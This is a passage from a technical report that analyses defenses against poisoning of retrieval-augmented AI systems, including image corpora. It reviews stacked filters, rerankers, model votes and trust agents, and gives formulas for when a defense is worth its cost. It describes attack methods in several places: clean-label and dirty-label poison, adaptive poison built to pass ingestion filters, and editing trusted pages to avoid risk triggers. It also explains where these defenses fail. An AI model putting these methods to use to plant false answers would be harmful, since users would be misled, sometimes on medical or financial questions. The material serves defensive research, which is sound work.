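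One remedy is to retrieve spare items. RAGuard retrieves three times as many passages as the language model will read, passes on the best of those left after filtering, and searches further if none are left. This keeps the prompt full but doesn't necessarily supply more votes. In one of the text collections used to test RAGuard, most questions had at most five relevant passages, so many of the replacements would be irrelevant.

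The order of the defenses can also cause software faults. When Bhowmik wrapped four defenses around one another, the reranker lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. He noticed and fixed the fault because the program crashed. If the reranker had silently returned nothing, the test might have recorded the fault as a loss of utility from stacking.

### A worked stack

This example follows an unattacked query with an uploaded photograph through a purifier, a filter and a keyword vote. Three of the five retrieved items support the answer. The assumptions are as follows:

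- The operator purifies the corpus in advance. This pushes each relevant item out of the top five with probability 5%, and another item takes its place. The 5% is invented, because Liu and colleagues report the loss of accuracy on OVEN but not of recall.
- The filter checks images against captions and takes 0.12 seconds per item, the rate implied by *DSPrompt*'s multimodal timings. It wrongly removes 5.7% of clean items, a rate borrowed from a text filter, and fetches no replacements.
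- The search takes 0.6 seconds. Token counts and VLM speed are those of the earlier aggregation example, so a call with five items takes 2.4 seconds, a call with one item 1.45 and the final call 1.2.
- All errors are independent, and the vote keeps a word if at least two answers contain it.

| Defenses running | Relevant items kept | VLM calls per query | Seconds, calls in sequence | Seconds, item calls in parallel |
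|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Purifier | 95.0% | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Filter | 94.3% | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Vote | 100% | 6 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| All three | 89.6% | 5.7 | 9.3 | 3.9 |

The filter takes 0.6 seconds. When the vote's calls run in sequence, the filter adds only 0.2 seconds to the total time, because it leaves an average of 4.7 items instead of five. When the calls run in parallel, removing an item saves compute but no waiting time, so the filter adds the full 0.6 seconds.

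The loss of recall affects the guarantee more often than it affects the answer. At least two of the three supporting items survive for 97.0% of questions, so the vote can usually still produce the right answer. All three survive for only 71.9%, so more than a quarter of these questions lose their guarantee against a single poisoned item.

If the purifier's and filter's errors are not independent, recall can range from 89.3%, when they never harm the same items, to 94.3%, when their errors overlap fully. Recall can fall below this range if purification changes the filter's error rate. If it raises the filter's false-positive rate from 5.7% to 14%, as in the example above, recall falls to 81.7%, and all three supporting items survive for only 55% of questions.

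## What have tests of stacked defenses measured?

The worked example of a stack used assumed error rates, but four studies from 2026 ran real defenses together, three of them on text alone. One tested all eight combinations of three layers on the construction-regulation system mentioned earlier. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations of two layers. This report calls its system RAGuard-ZKIP, after its Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch filter, because it is unrelated to the RAGuard filter discussed above. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) attacked a three-layer pipeline with published poison and then with poison adapted to the defense. The multimodal study is *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (Singh, Pahuja and colleagues, 2026).

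| Study | Corpus | Sample | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | Text-only: UK building guidance, 850 passages and a graph of extracted facts | 150 questions, 72 of them targeted, three runs each | Provenance filter, graph check, citation check |
| Kumar and colleagues | Text-only: 1,000 samples from Natural Questions | 33 to 190 attackable queries per condition, one run | Hardened retriever, leave-one-out filter |
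| Mohanty and colleagues | Text-only: 2.68 million Natural Questions passages, plus other corpora | 100 targeted questions, three trials | Ingestion filter, reranker, vote by three models |
| Singh and colleagues | Multimodal: text and images in one index | 43,774 attacks, 10,943 of them in the ablation | Up to five checks by one model, with a running memory |

### A filter that helped and a check that withheld answers

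He's system answers questions such as how wide an escape stair must be. He planted five passages for each of 72 questions and none for the other 78.

The retrieval filter ranks a passage higher if its document is on an approved list and the file is unchanged, and lower if the document is not on the list. The graph check compares numerical claims in the graph with a table of 145 official values and deletes links that contradict them. After the language model has written an answer, the citation check uses a smaller model to classify each sentence as supported by the cited evidence, contradicted by it, or neither. Unless the evidence supports every sentence, the system withholds the answer and tells the user to consult the original document.

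Both accuracy columns below count a refusal as a wrong answer.

| Layers running (text-only) | Attack success rate (ASR) | Targeted questions refused | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on untargeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
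| Filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Filter and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph and citation checks | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

The 23.1% in the bottom row follows from the 9.0 points that the graph check cost when the other two layers were running.

The filter alone raised accuracy under attack by 43.5 percentage points, which He reports as 0.435. It added only 14.8 points when the citation check was already running. The difference is the interaction of about −29 points mentioned earlier. The filter kept planted passages out of the prompt in both cases, but the citation check still withheld most answers, including correct ones. Adding that check to the filter lowered accuracy under attack by 66.2 points.

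The answers that passed the citation check were no more reliable than those from the filter alone. With both defenses running, 84.0% of the answers that passed were correct, compared with 85.6% with the filter alone. Without the filter, only 16.7% of the answers that passed were correct, because a planted passage supports the false answer that cites it and the check therefore lets that answer through.

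The two configurations with an ASR of zero therefore look safer than they are. Before the first attack, He set the passing mark at no more than half the undefended ASR, which came to 7.87%. Six of the seven defended configurations met it, but four of those six refused more than two-thirds of the targeted questions. In the main test, the citation check refused because it could not confirm the answers, and it never found that the evidence contradicted one. He later corrected faults in two layers and reran all eight configurations after each correction. Every configuration with the citation check again had lower accuracy under attack than the undefended system.

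The graph check had no measurable effect on accuracy under attack. It changed accuracy by between −2.8 and +2.8 points, depending on the other layers, while the undefended system's accuracy varied from 38.9% to 47.2% between repeats. The attack used false claims about when a rule applies, which can't be disproved with a table of numbers.

### What the filter cost on clean queries

Untargeted questions gave only an approximate measure of clean accuracy because they shared an index with poison meant for other questions, so He also tested the retrieval filter on an index with no poison. Clean accuracy did not change. The lower confidence bound was a loss of 4.64 points, just within the five-point limit He had set beforehand.

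A variant of the same filter lost 32.0 points on the same index, or about a third of all questions, while the original had no measured loss. The difference came from which part of the graph search the filter used to judge whether a passage looked out of place, a setting that an operator could easily overlook.

The version with the smaller utility loss relied on an approved list that contained every genuine document and none of the planted ones, which many corpora don't have. Every genuine document got the same bonus, so the order of genuine passages didn't change. An operator who accepts photographs from strangers has no such list and has to judge the content itself, so He's result does not show that a filter for an open image corpus would lose as little utility.

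### When one layer provides all the measured protection

In RAGuard-ZKIP, the first layer is a retriever trained on genuine passages and false rewrites of them, which learns to rank the rewrites lower. The second is a leave-one-out filter. It generates an answer from all the retrieved passages, then generates another answer with each passage missing in turn. For passage *i* it computes

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

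where sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage *i*, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when that passage is missing. A passage scores highly if removing it changes the answer and makes the model more certain. The filter discards the passage with the highest score.

For the question about the airliner's developer, suppose that removing a planted passage changes the answer from "Aerovision" to "Boeing", with a similarity of 0.5, and lowers the uncertainty by 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The passage scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If there is no attack and only one passage names the developer, removing that passage also changes the answer, again with a similarity of 0.5. But the model becomes less certain, so the second term is zero and the passage scores 0.5. That may still be the highest score among the clean passages, in which case the filter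 deletes the only passage that answers the question, unless a threshold prevents it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this kind of false positive.

They tested the layers on Natural Questions with 10% of the samples poisoned:

| Layers running (text-only) | Recall@5 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 10.1% |
| Hardened retriever | 31.9% | 7.2% |
| Leave-one-out filter | 25.9% | 0% |
| Both | 31.4% | 0% |

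The filter alone reduced measured attack success to zero, so adding the hardened retriever could not lower it further. Adding the retriever did raise recall by 5.5 points over the filter alone. It might also protect against attacks that get past the filter, but this test included none.

The attack was weak even without defenses. ASR in this study counts an attack only if the planted passage outranks the genuine one and also misleads the model, and it was at most 10.1% in any undefended test with the ordinary retriever. With at most 190 attackable queries per condition, the drop from 10.1% to 7.2% is at most five or six queries. When 5% of the samples were poisoned, the hardened retriever had a higher ASR than the ordinary one, 9.1% against 6.1%. The ASRs of zero are also uncertain, because a true rate of about 1.6% would remain plausible even after no successes in 190 attempts.

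Kumar and colleagues measured utility by recall and the rank of the first relevant passage, so their results don't show how many correct answers were lost because of the defense. They ran the filter only with 10% or 30% of the samples poisoned, never on a clean corpus. At 30%, the filter lowered the hardened retriever's recall from 31.8% to 27.4%.

### What leave-one-out costs with images

With *k* retrieved items, the method needs *k* + 1 generator passes, one with every item and *k* that each omit a different item. Five items therefore require six passes and ten require eleven, compared with one pass in an undefended system. If the filter removes only one item, the method needs no further pass, because it has already generated the answer without that item.

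Kumar and colleagues estimate that an operator with local hardware could batch the passes and cut the wait to roughly that of two generations. Batching doesn't remove the extra compute, which would be considerable for a VLM. With the token counts assumed earlier for aggregation, leave-one-out with five image-text pairs takes 36,300 input tokens, compared with 7,050 for a single prompt and 12,350 for isolated calls. The total is high because each of the five shorter prompts still contains four pairs and the user's photograph.

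The tests also placed at most one planted passage in each query's top five. If two passages make the same false claim, removing either one barely changes the answer, so both get low scores. Liu and colleagues' dirty-label attack filled all three top places in their multimodal tests, so removing any one planted pair would leave the other two in the prompt. The filter would then probably miss the attack while still making the extra calls. Kumar and colleagues describe planted passages that support one another as the method's central weakness. They have written code for a version that removes several passages in turn, but have not yet reported results for it.

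### Layers that depend on the same evidence

TriShieldRAG also fails when planted documents support one another. Its first layer screens each document's wording when the document enters the corpus. The second layer reranks the retrieved documents by trust, which combines source, consistency and similarity to the query, with similarity weighted least. In the third layer, three language models from different vendors answer from the remaining documents. If they disagree, the system can retrieve again and hold one more vote. A query therefore takes three model calls, or six with the second vote, compared with one for the undefended system.

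| Attack (text-only) | ASR, undefended | ASR, all three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, Natural Questions | 79% | 1% |
| Adaptive, Natural Questions | 56% | 62% |
| Adaptive, HotpotQA | 86% | 85% |

The adaptive attacker knew how the first layer worked and got all 500 tested documents past it without access to the retriever. Once those documents were in the corpus, the other two layers gave no measurable protection. The 1% result against the fixed attack therefore depended on the first layer.

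The reranker and the vote fail together because they use the same retrieved documents. If most of those documents are planted, a reranker that rewards consistency can rank them highly because they agree with one another, and the three models then receive the same misleading context. Mohanty and colleagues find that these two layers recover the right answer only while planted documents are a small minority of the search results. When the context was uniformly poisoned, agreement among the models reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and attack success approached 99%.

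A majority vote among models helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose a context misleads each of three models 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong 21.6% of the time. If they are always wrong on the same questions, the vote is wrong 30% of the time, and the two extra calls add no protection. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that giving each passage its own call, as RobustRAG does, is better founded than using models from different vendors.

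The six-point difference in the adaptive result on Natural Questions may partly reflect which models answered, because the undefended system used a single model and the defended one used a panel. The result therefore does not prove that the layers made the system easier to attack.

The adapted poison was also less effective against the undefended system, with an ASR of 56% compared with 79% for the original. An attacker who can choose between the two would get 79% without the defense and 62% with it, so the defense still lowered ASR by 17 points. A more determined attacker could probably reduce that margin. Mohanty and colleagues describe their adaptive attacker as minimal because it performed no optimisation and reused the original false claims.

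### Does checking five times help?

Singh and colleagues studied an agentic multimodal system, in which a language model plans several steps and can call outside tools. They added a separate "trust agent", an instance of GPT-4o that checks the user's query, the planned action, the retrieved data, the output of tools and the final answer. At each check, it can approve the material, rewrite it or stop the process. It also keeps a short running summary of anything suspicious, which it reads at the next check.

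The memory exists because repeating a check may add no protection. If the same model applies the same test to effectively the same content, every check gives the same verdict, so five checks catch no more poison than one. The checks also wrongly flag the same clean items, so repeating them loses no more clean items but still adds delay and compute.

A memory allows weak signs of an attack to add up. A slightly suspicious document at retrieval and a slightly suspicious answer based on it might together trigger a block, even if neither would alone. A memory can also raise the false-positive rate, because it could block a legitimate query that looks odd twice.

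The ablation that tests this idea covers only the 10,943 text-poisoning attacks of the 43,774 in the full set. All the figures are attack success rates, and the rate without defenses was 76.5%.

| Text attacks on a multimodal system | Check on the final answer only | Checks at all five points |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 56.7% (inferred) | 56.7% |
| With memory | 43.9% | 30.3% |

Adding a memory to a system with five checks lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 26.4 points. Going from one check to five in a system with a memory lowered it by 13.6 points. These results support using memory and multiple checks together.

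The top-left figure is not a measurement. Singh and colleagues filled it in by assuming that the checks were perfectly correlated, so the table can't confirm that repeated checks without memory add nothing. Their claim that memory and multiple checks reinforce each other also depends on it. Write *x* for the missing rate. The interaction is then

30.3 − 43.9 − 56.7 + x = x − 70.3

With *x* = 56.7, the interaction is −13.6 points, an extra reduction in ASR from combining the two. If a single check without memory did nothing and *x* were 76.5, the interaction would be +6.2 points, so the two together would reduce ASR by less than the sum of their separate effects.

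The inferred value also fits poorly with the published algorithm, in which the memory starts empty for each query. If the only check comes at the end, there is nothing to remember, so the two systems with a single check should perform about the same, but they differ by 12.8 points in the table. The measured run may have updated the memory in some other way, or the inferred value may be wrong.

The reported size of the protection is also inconsistent. The full system's ASR is 30.3% in the ablation but 15.7% in the main results for the same group of attacks. Singh and colleagues do not explain this 14.6-point difference, which is larger than the 13.6 points they attribute to adding checkpoints.

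### How did they measure the "negligible" utility cost?

Singh and colleagues measured utility on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a text-only benchmark. They scored the results with ARES, an automated evaluation framework. Context relevance fell from 0.88 to 0.87, and answer relevance stayed at 0.93.

These scores suggest that the trust agent rarely blocked ordinary text questions, since a refusal should get a low relevance score. They don't measure whether the answers were correct. For example, "Aerovision Industries developed this aircraft" is a relevant but false answer to the question about the airliner. The trust agent can also rewrite retrieved material, which could remove a detail without making the answer less relevant. The test used no images, so it didn't measure how often the defense damages or blocks clean visual evidence.

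The mean response time, which the description "negligible" doesn't cover, rose from 2.59 to 8.64 seconds on 100 of the text questions, or 3.34 times the original. Singh and colleagues estimate that each query used 3,500 to 5,000 more input tokens and 800 to 1,200 more output tokens. Most of the delay comes from running the checks one after another. A check that uses the memory has to wait for the previous check to update it, so an operator could not run all the checks in parallel without changing how the memory works.

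The attack success rate (ASR) fell by an average factor of 6.50 across attack types. This average weights each type equally, so the two largest reductions (factors of 14.4 and 11.2) raise it. Weighted by the number of attacks, ASR fell from about 66% to about 27%, a factor of roughly 2.4. For the largest group, 14,400 attacks meant to make the system choose the wrong tool, ASR fell only from 82.1% to 63.5%.

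The image results come from 4,000 pictures with adversarial text printed on them. When software extracted that text and passed it to the model, the defense lowered ASR from 22.3% to 2.0%. When the model read the pictures directly, ASR fell from 10.1% to 5.5%. Singh and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the trust agent's reliance on text. None of these pictures tests the clean-label attack, which changes pixels without adding a readable message.

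### What is missing for image corpora

None of the multimodal studies discussed here combines purification, reranking, filtering and aggregation on a corpus of images. Singh and colleagues varied the memory and the number of checks, and their ablation used text attacks. Liu and colleagues measured purification without the other three. *DSPrompt* compared a reranker with a hardened retriever, Ha and colleagues tested filters, and Eletter and colleagues tested aggregation without a retriever. These studies measured the loss of utility from some defenses separately, but not how the four families interact.

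A factorial test of four defenses needs 16 configurations, each run on a clean corpus and a poisoned one, for a total of 32,000 queries with 1,000 questions per run. Half of the configurations would include aggregation. At the speeds assumed in the worked stack, with five retrieved items, the VLM calls would take about 48 GPU-hours. Purifying a corpus the size of OVEN, the benchmark in Liu and colleagues' purification test, would add about 92 more. The total is about 140 GPU-hours, excluding reranking, filtering and new embeddings, so compute alone is unlikely to explain why the test is missing. At an accuracy near 80%, 1,000 questions per run could detect an interaction of about five points between two defenses.

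## How common must poisoning be for a defense to repay its cost?

Purification lowered clean accuracy on OVEN by 12 percentage points. That loss brings no benefit if nobody attacks the corpus, but if attackers have planted poison for many of the questions users ask, the purifier can prevent more wrong answers than it causes. Whether it does depends on the share of queries that attackers target, which is easy to confuse with two other percentages.

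### Three rates that can differ by a factor of 100,000

The targeted-query share is the fraction of all user queries for which an attacker has planted poison. It differs from the corpus share, the fraction of stored items that are poisoned, and from the retrieved poison share introduced earlier.

Five dirty-label pairs are about 0.001% of InfoSeek's 481,782 pairs, yet in Liu and colleagues' multimodal tests they raised the retrieved poison share for the targeted question to 100%. The targeted-query share can't be calculated from either percentage because it depends on how often users submit that question with that photograph.

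A single poisoned pair per question can be enough for an attack to succeed. Liu and colleagues also tried deleting pairs whose image files were exact duplicates, which left one dirty-label pair per question. That pair took only a third of the top-three places, but the VLM still gave the attacker's answer to 54% of the InfoSeek questions and 78% of the OVEN questions.

One item can also target many queries. *DSPrompt* tested its multimodal defense against an attack that moves an image's embedding towards the centre of a category, such as one type of scene. The Places365 benchmark has 365 categories, so if queries were spread evenly over them, one planted pair in a pool of two million would target about 0.27% of queries. A global attack on another benchmark, WebQA, planted five documents and got poison into the top three results for 94% of queries.

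*DSPrompt* also varied the number of planted items on Places365 from one to ten:

| Planted items (multimodal) | ASR, no defense | ASR, hardened retriever | Queries with poison in the top three, no defense | Queries with poison in the top three, hardened retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.15% | 6.66% | 88.05% | 6.96% |
| 3 | 82.71% | 6.68% | 88.52% | 6.99% |
| 5 | 82.77% | 6.71% | 88.66% | 6.99% |
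| 10 | 82.77% | 6.71% | 88.66% | 6.99% |

Planting ten times as many poisoned items raised the attack success rate (ASR) by less than two percentage points, with or without the defense. The attack probably aims the extra items at the same category centre as the first, so a query that doesn't retrieve one of them won't retrieve the others either.

The retrieval columns count a query once, whether one or all three of its top results are poisoned, so the test can't show whether the share of retrieved results that were poisoned rose. This matters little for a hardened retriever that keeps out nearly all the poison, but a majority vote depends on that share.

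### The break-even share

Write *t* for the targeted-query share, *c* for the accuracy that a defense loses on untargeted queries and *g* for the accuracy it regains on targeted ones. Across all queries, the defense changes average accuracy by

t·g − (1 − t)·c

which is positive when *t* exceeds

q* = c / (c + g)

On OVEN, *c* is 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12. Without a defense, accuracy under the clean-label attack was 0.08. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy after purification was still 0.20 below the original. If the original is the 0.82 measured with no attack and no purifier, accuracy after purification was 0.62, so *g* is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54 and q* is 0.12/0.66 ≈ 0.18. Purification would then raise average accuracy only if attackers targeted more than about 18% of queries.

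The dirty-label attack is harder to work out because Liu and colleagues report the change in ASR but not in accuracy. ASR fell by 0.04. If every answer that no longer matched the attacker's target was correct, *g* is 0.04 and q* is 75%. Accuracy started at 0.02 and could be at most 0.08 after purification, since ASR was still 0.92, so *g* is at most 0.06 and q* is at least 67%. If the answers that changed were still wrong, purification would never produce a net gain in accuracy.

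These figures are based on 50 questions. The 95% interval for *c* is narrowest if purification spoiled six answers and corrected none, and even then it runs from about 3 to 21 points. With *g* fixed at 0.54, that interval gives a q* between 5% and 28%.

The attacker's choice of method matters more than this uncertainty. If the attacker used clean-label poison on half of the targeted queries and dirty-label poison on the other half, *g* would average 0.29 and q* would be 29%. An attacker who knew about the purifier would have good reason to switch to dirty-label poison wherever the mismatch between picture and text could go unnoticed, which would push q* towards 75%.

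Other defenses have very different break-even points. Searching InfoSeek with the question alone lowered clean accuracy by 80 points, to 15%. Accuracy under attack is unlikely to exceed what the same system achieves without an attack, so *g* is probably at most 0.15, and q* is at least 84%. He's text-only provenance filter had no measured loss and a *g* of 43.5 points, so it gives a net benefit at any targeted-query share. However, his confidence interval included a 4.64-point loss, which would raise the break-even share to 9.6%. A service that expects a smaller share of targeted queries therefore can't be sure the filter would help.

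The formula can also be turned round. An operator who expects a targeted-query share of *t* can afford to lose at most

c = g·t / (1 − t)

At a share of 1% and a *g* of 0.54, the limit is about half a percentage point. In a test with 50 questions, one wrong answer changes the score by two points, so the test is too small to show whether a defense is within the limit.

Delay and compute add another term because they affect every query, poisoned or not. If an operator judges them to be as bad as losing *e* correct answers per query, the break-even poisoning rate becomes q* = (c + e)/(c + g). For a defense with no accuracy loss, this is e/g, so a slow vote can do more harm than good even if it never spoils an answer.

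### When the attacker's answer does more harm than an ordinary mistake

Average accuracy treats all wrong answers alike. To weight them differently, count a correct answer as 1, an ordinary wrong answer as 0 and the attacker's answer as −h. If the defense lowers ASR by *d*, then

q* = c / (c + g + h·d)

For purification on OVEN, *d* is 0.66 against the clean-label attack and 0.04 against the dirty-label attack. The dirty-label column assumes that *g* is 0.04.

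| Penalty *h* | Break-even share, clean-label | Break-even share, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 75% |
| 1 | 9% | 60% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2.9% |

With *h* at 10, the purifier breaks even at a clean-label poisoning rate below 2% of queries. This threshold depends so strongly on *h* that an operator could justify almost any decision by choosing a suitable value.

High stakes alone don't justify a large *h*, which has to come from a difference between the attacker's answers and accidental wrong ones. Wrong answers are dangerous in a hospital, for example, but the purifier causes them too. If every wrong answer carries the same penalty, the losses and gains grow by the same factor, and q* goes back to 18%.

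An attacker's false answer often differs from an accidental error because the attacker chooses both the question and the answer, and writes supporting text to make the answer convincing. Liu and colleagues give the examples of steering shoppers towards a particular brand and suggesting that a patient is in critical condition. An accidental error is less likely to serve someone's interests, and may be a refusal or an obviously wrong name.

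For some attacks, *h* should be close to zero. For example, the category attack in *DSPrompt*'s tests makes the system reply "I don't know", and users can recognise that reply and look elsewhere. A defense that prevented this attack but caused confident errors on other questions might do more harm than the attack itself.

Average accuracy also barely changes when an attack harms very few queries. Suppose a service answers 100,000 queries a month, and an attacker targets one question that 20 users ask. With the OVEN accuracies, accuracy on that question falls from 82% to 8%, but the service's average accuracy falls by only 0.015 percentage points, which ordinary monitoring would not detect. If the question is about a drug dose, most of those 20 users may receive the same false number.

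Purifying the whole corpus to protect the questions that could cause serious harm would lose about 12,000 correct answers a month. It would regain 11 correct answers and prevent 13 of the attacker's answers, so it makes sense only if *h* reaches about 900. An operator who knows which questions could cause serious harm would do better to set a separate ASR limit for them and protect them individually.

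### How much of the top-k can be poisoned before a defense fails?

*g* also depends on the share of retrieved documents that are poisoned. Mohanty and colleagues measured how much planted evidence the reranker in their text-only system could tolerate. The reranker's trust score includes a consistency score, which measures how much of a document's wording also appears in the other retrieved documents. The researchers had predicted that planted documents would start to outscore clean ones when half of the results were planted.

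| Text-only dataset | Predicted threshold | Measured threshold | Planted documents needed in a top five | Questions whose most trusted document was planted, with four of five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5 | 0.214 | 2 | 32% |
| HotpotQA | 0.5 | 0.251 | 2 | 63% |
| MS MARCO | 0.5 | 0.558 | 3 | 12% |

The prediction was based on the number of documents, but the score is calculated from the words they share. Planted documents that all support one false claim use much of the same vocabulary, so they can dominate the pooled text even when they are a minority. The Natural Questions figure looks reliable because two separate halves of the question set gave similar values, 0.209 and 0.219.

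Mohanty and colleagues then tried to predict the threshold with a formula based on how similar the planted documents were to one another and how similar the clean ones were. Before testing MS MARCO, they recorded a prediction that its threshold would be below 0.214. The measured threshold was 0.558, and they withdrew the formula. MS MARCO consists of short web snippets full of stock phrases, which makes its clean passages unusually similar to each other. An operator therefore has to measure the threshold on their own corpus. Photographs have no shared wording to count, so a reranker that compares images would need its own measurement.

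The source labels also helped the defense in these tests. The reranker received a tag marking every planted document as untrusted, which Mohanty and colleagues concede is unrealistic. Even so, documents that had passed the first layer did increasing damage as they took up more of the results:

| Planted documents in the top five (text-only) | ASR, defended system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 13% |
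| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 99% |

The largest step, 29 points, comes between one planted document and two, where the share crosses the Natural Questions threshold. The table has no matching column for an undefended system, so it doesn't give *g* at each share.

Removing clean passages can push a system over the threshold even if the attacker plants no more poisoned ones. Suppose one of five retrieved passages is poisoned, and a filter misses it but wrongly removes a quarter of the clean ones. On average, three clean passages remain, and the poisoned share rises from 0.20 to 0.25, which crosses the threshold on Natural Questions. Filtering before reranking can therefore make the reranker a weaker defense.

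Mohanty and colleagues make a similar argument about approximate search, which saves time by examining only part of the index. At their fastest setting, it found 72% of the passages that an exact search would return. They calculate that this would raise one planted document's effective share from 0.20 to about 0.26, but the calculation assumes that nothing replaces the missing passages. A search normally replaces them with weaker matches, so the planted document would still be one of five, though the others would be less relevant overall.

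### Who can plant an item, and what does it cost them?

If a corpus draws on public sites, moderators may stop dirty-label pairs but probably not clean-label ones. For company documents, Shereen and colleagues consider both an insider who can add or edit files and an outsider whose web pages the company's system collects.

The software that stores the embeddings doesn't necessarily restrict either of them. Mohanty and colleagues note that databases such as Milvus are built for many people to write to at once, while the search library FAISS doesn't track who owns a document or control who may add one. The surrounding system has to enforce those rules. So a medical image archive that accepts files only from hospital staff would mainly be exposed to insiders and stolen accounts. If it also retrieved pictures from the web, it would be exposed to poisoned pictures there too.

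All of this describes who could attack, but none of the studies discussed here measured the targeted-query share of a working system. The researchers chose the targets themselves, using all 50 questions in Liu and colleagues' attack tests and 72 of 150 in He's. An average over He's 150 questions would describe a service where attackers target 48% of queries. An operator can calculate q* from published results but has no measured share to compare it with.

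Search logs can at least give an upper limit on the share of queries that outsiders are influencing through the corpus. If only 3% of queries retrieve any item that an outsider could have written, outsiders are influencing at most 3% of queries this way. That is far below the 18% at which purification breaks even against clean-label poison with no extra penalty. The limit doesn't cover insiders, and it can rise if outsiders start adding items designed to be retrieved.

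The computation needed to make poison is unlikely to deter attackers. Liu and colleagues optimised a clean-label image in less than a minute on one A6000 GPU, so five images for one question take under five minutes. With a quarter of the usual optimisation steps, the attack still reached an ASR of 78% on InfoSeek. Dirty-label poison needs no image optimisation. Purifying OVEN took about 92 GPU-hours, enough to make images for about 1,100 questions, though this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different GPUs.

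An attacker may still find it difficult to target 18% of queries. If a service received 10,000 different questions equally often, an attacker planting five pairs for each targeted question would need 9,000 pairs, or about 1.8% of a corpus the size of InfoSeek's. Getting that many past an operator is probably harder than generating them. But if 50 popular questions made up 18% of the traffic, the attacker would need only 250 pairs.

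A defense can make each attack take longer to prepare. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a text-only study, reports that optimising the attack took 15 minutes without accounting for defenses, 42 minutes when adapting it to a reranker, and 51 minutes when adapting it to a reranker plus a search that also matches keywords. The reranker lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 57.5% to 46.8%, and adapting the attack raised it to 51.2%. With both defenses, ASR fell to 41.5%, and adapting the attack raised it to 44.1%. Adapting to both defenses roughly tripled the attacker's time, but it still took under an hour, while the reranker slows down every query the service answers.

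### Defending only the risky queries

An always-on defense exposes all traffic to its utility losses, as He's citation check did with its refusals, while a selective defense runs only when the query or its results look risky.

Suppose the trigger fires on a share *s* of targeted queries and a share *u* of untargeted ones, and that the defense works equally well on any query it runs on. Then

q* = u·c / (u·c + s·g)

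A hypothetical trigger that activated purification on 80% of targeted queries and 5% of the rest would lower the defense's break-even share from 18% to 1.4% for clean-label poison, and from 75% to 16% for dirty-label poison, but it would leave a fifth of targeted queries unprotected. A trigger that fired at random would activate purification on equal shares of both groups (*s* = *u*), so the break-even share wouldn't change.

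Votes and other checks that run at query time can easily be limited to some queries. The keyword vote described earlier makes six model calls for five retrieved items. If it ran on 5% of queries, the average would be 1.25 calls per query. Purifying a corpus changes the embeddings used in every search, so to apply it selectively, the operator would have to keep both an original and a purified index and send only risky queries to the purified one. That would limit the loss of clean accuracy but would not reduce the 92 GPU-hours of computation.

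Choosing the trigger is the hard part. A subject such as medication or payments is a reasonable trigger because it depends on the harm a false answer could do and doesn't require detecting the poison. An item from an unreviewed source is another reasonable trigger, if the source records are trustworthy.

Mohanty and colleagues suggest running their panel of three models only when the first two layers leave some uncertainty, but they didn't test this. Their results give reason to doubt that it would work. The adapted documents that got past the first layer scored well below its blocking threshold, so their scores would have indicated little uncertainty.

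Disagreement among the models is no better as a warning. Average agreement was 0.94 with no poison in the results, slightly below its level when every result was planted, so a disagreement trigger would probably fire less often for a fully poisoned query than for a clean one. The second search in the paper's system already relies on this trigger, and it starts by dropping the documents rated least trustworthy. It discarded a clean document on 11 of 100 questions with no poison in their results, on 6 with one planted document, and on none with three or four. The last result conflicts with the paper's explanation of the failure, which is that the second search drops clean documents because the reranker has come to rate the planted ones as more trustworthy.

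An attacker could also learn that unreviewed sources set off the trigger, and edit an established page instead of uploading a new one. If that lowered *s* to 5%, the same as *u*, the break-even share would return to 18% for clean-label poison, and 95% of the targeted queries would go undefended.

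## Are published costs reported consistently enough to compare defenses?

The break-even formula uses the accuracy a defense loses on untargeted queries and the accuracy it regains on targeted ones. To compare two defenses, an operator would need both numbers from tests that count questions, poison and correct answers in the same way. Multimodal studies don't yet provide such numbers. Of the eight studies in the tables below, only two clearly measured the quality of answers from clean material with a defense running.

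The first table lists the costs each study measured with a defense on, and the second describes the tests. "No" means the main text gives no such figure, and a question mark means the point is undetermined. M3Att is the medical attack mentioned earlier.

| Study (all multimodal) | Clean accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Latency | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | For purification and search changes | No | No | No | GPU-hours for purification |
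| Ha and colleagues | ? | Under attack | Set to 5% for two filters | No | No |
| *Hidden in the Metadata* | No | Under attack | No | No | No |
| Shereen and colleagues | Not with five pages | Yes, with five pages | ? | ? | ? |
| Liang and colleagues | ? | ? | No | ? | ? |
| Medical attack (M3Att) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Eletter and colleagues | Support score instead | No retriever | Share of clean texts passed over for memory | No | Calls, tokens, price |
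| *DSPrompt* | No, Task Fidelity instead | Similarity score instead | ? | Mean only | VLM calls |

| Study (all multimodal) | Test questions | Poison budget | Defenses combined | Attack adapted to a defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 50 per benchmark, 20 for search changes | 5 pairs per question | No | No |
| Ha and colleagues | 125 and 1,261 | 1 pair per question, or 1 or 5 for all | Text and image checks in one detector | No |
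| *Hidden in the Metadata* | 230 and 2,511 | 1 caption per question | No | Yes, to caption checks |
| Shereen and colleagues | ? | 1 page | ? | Yes |
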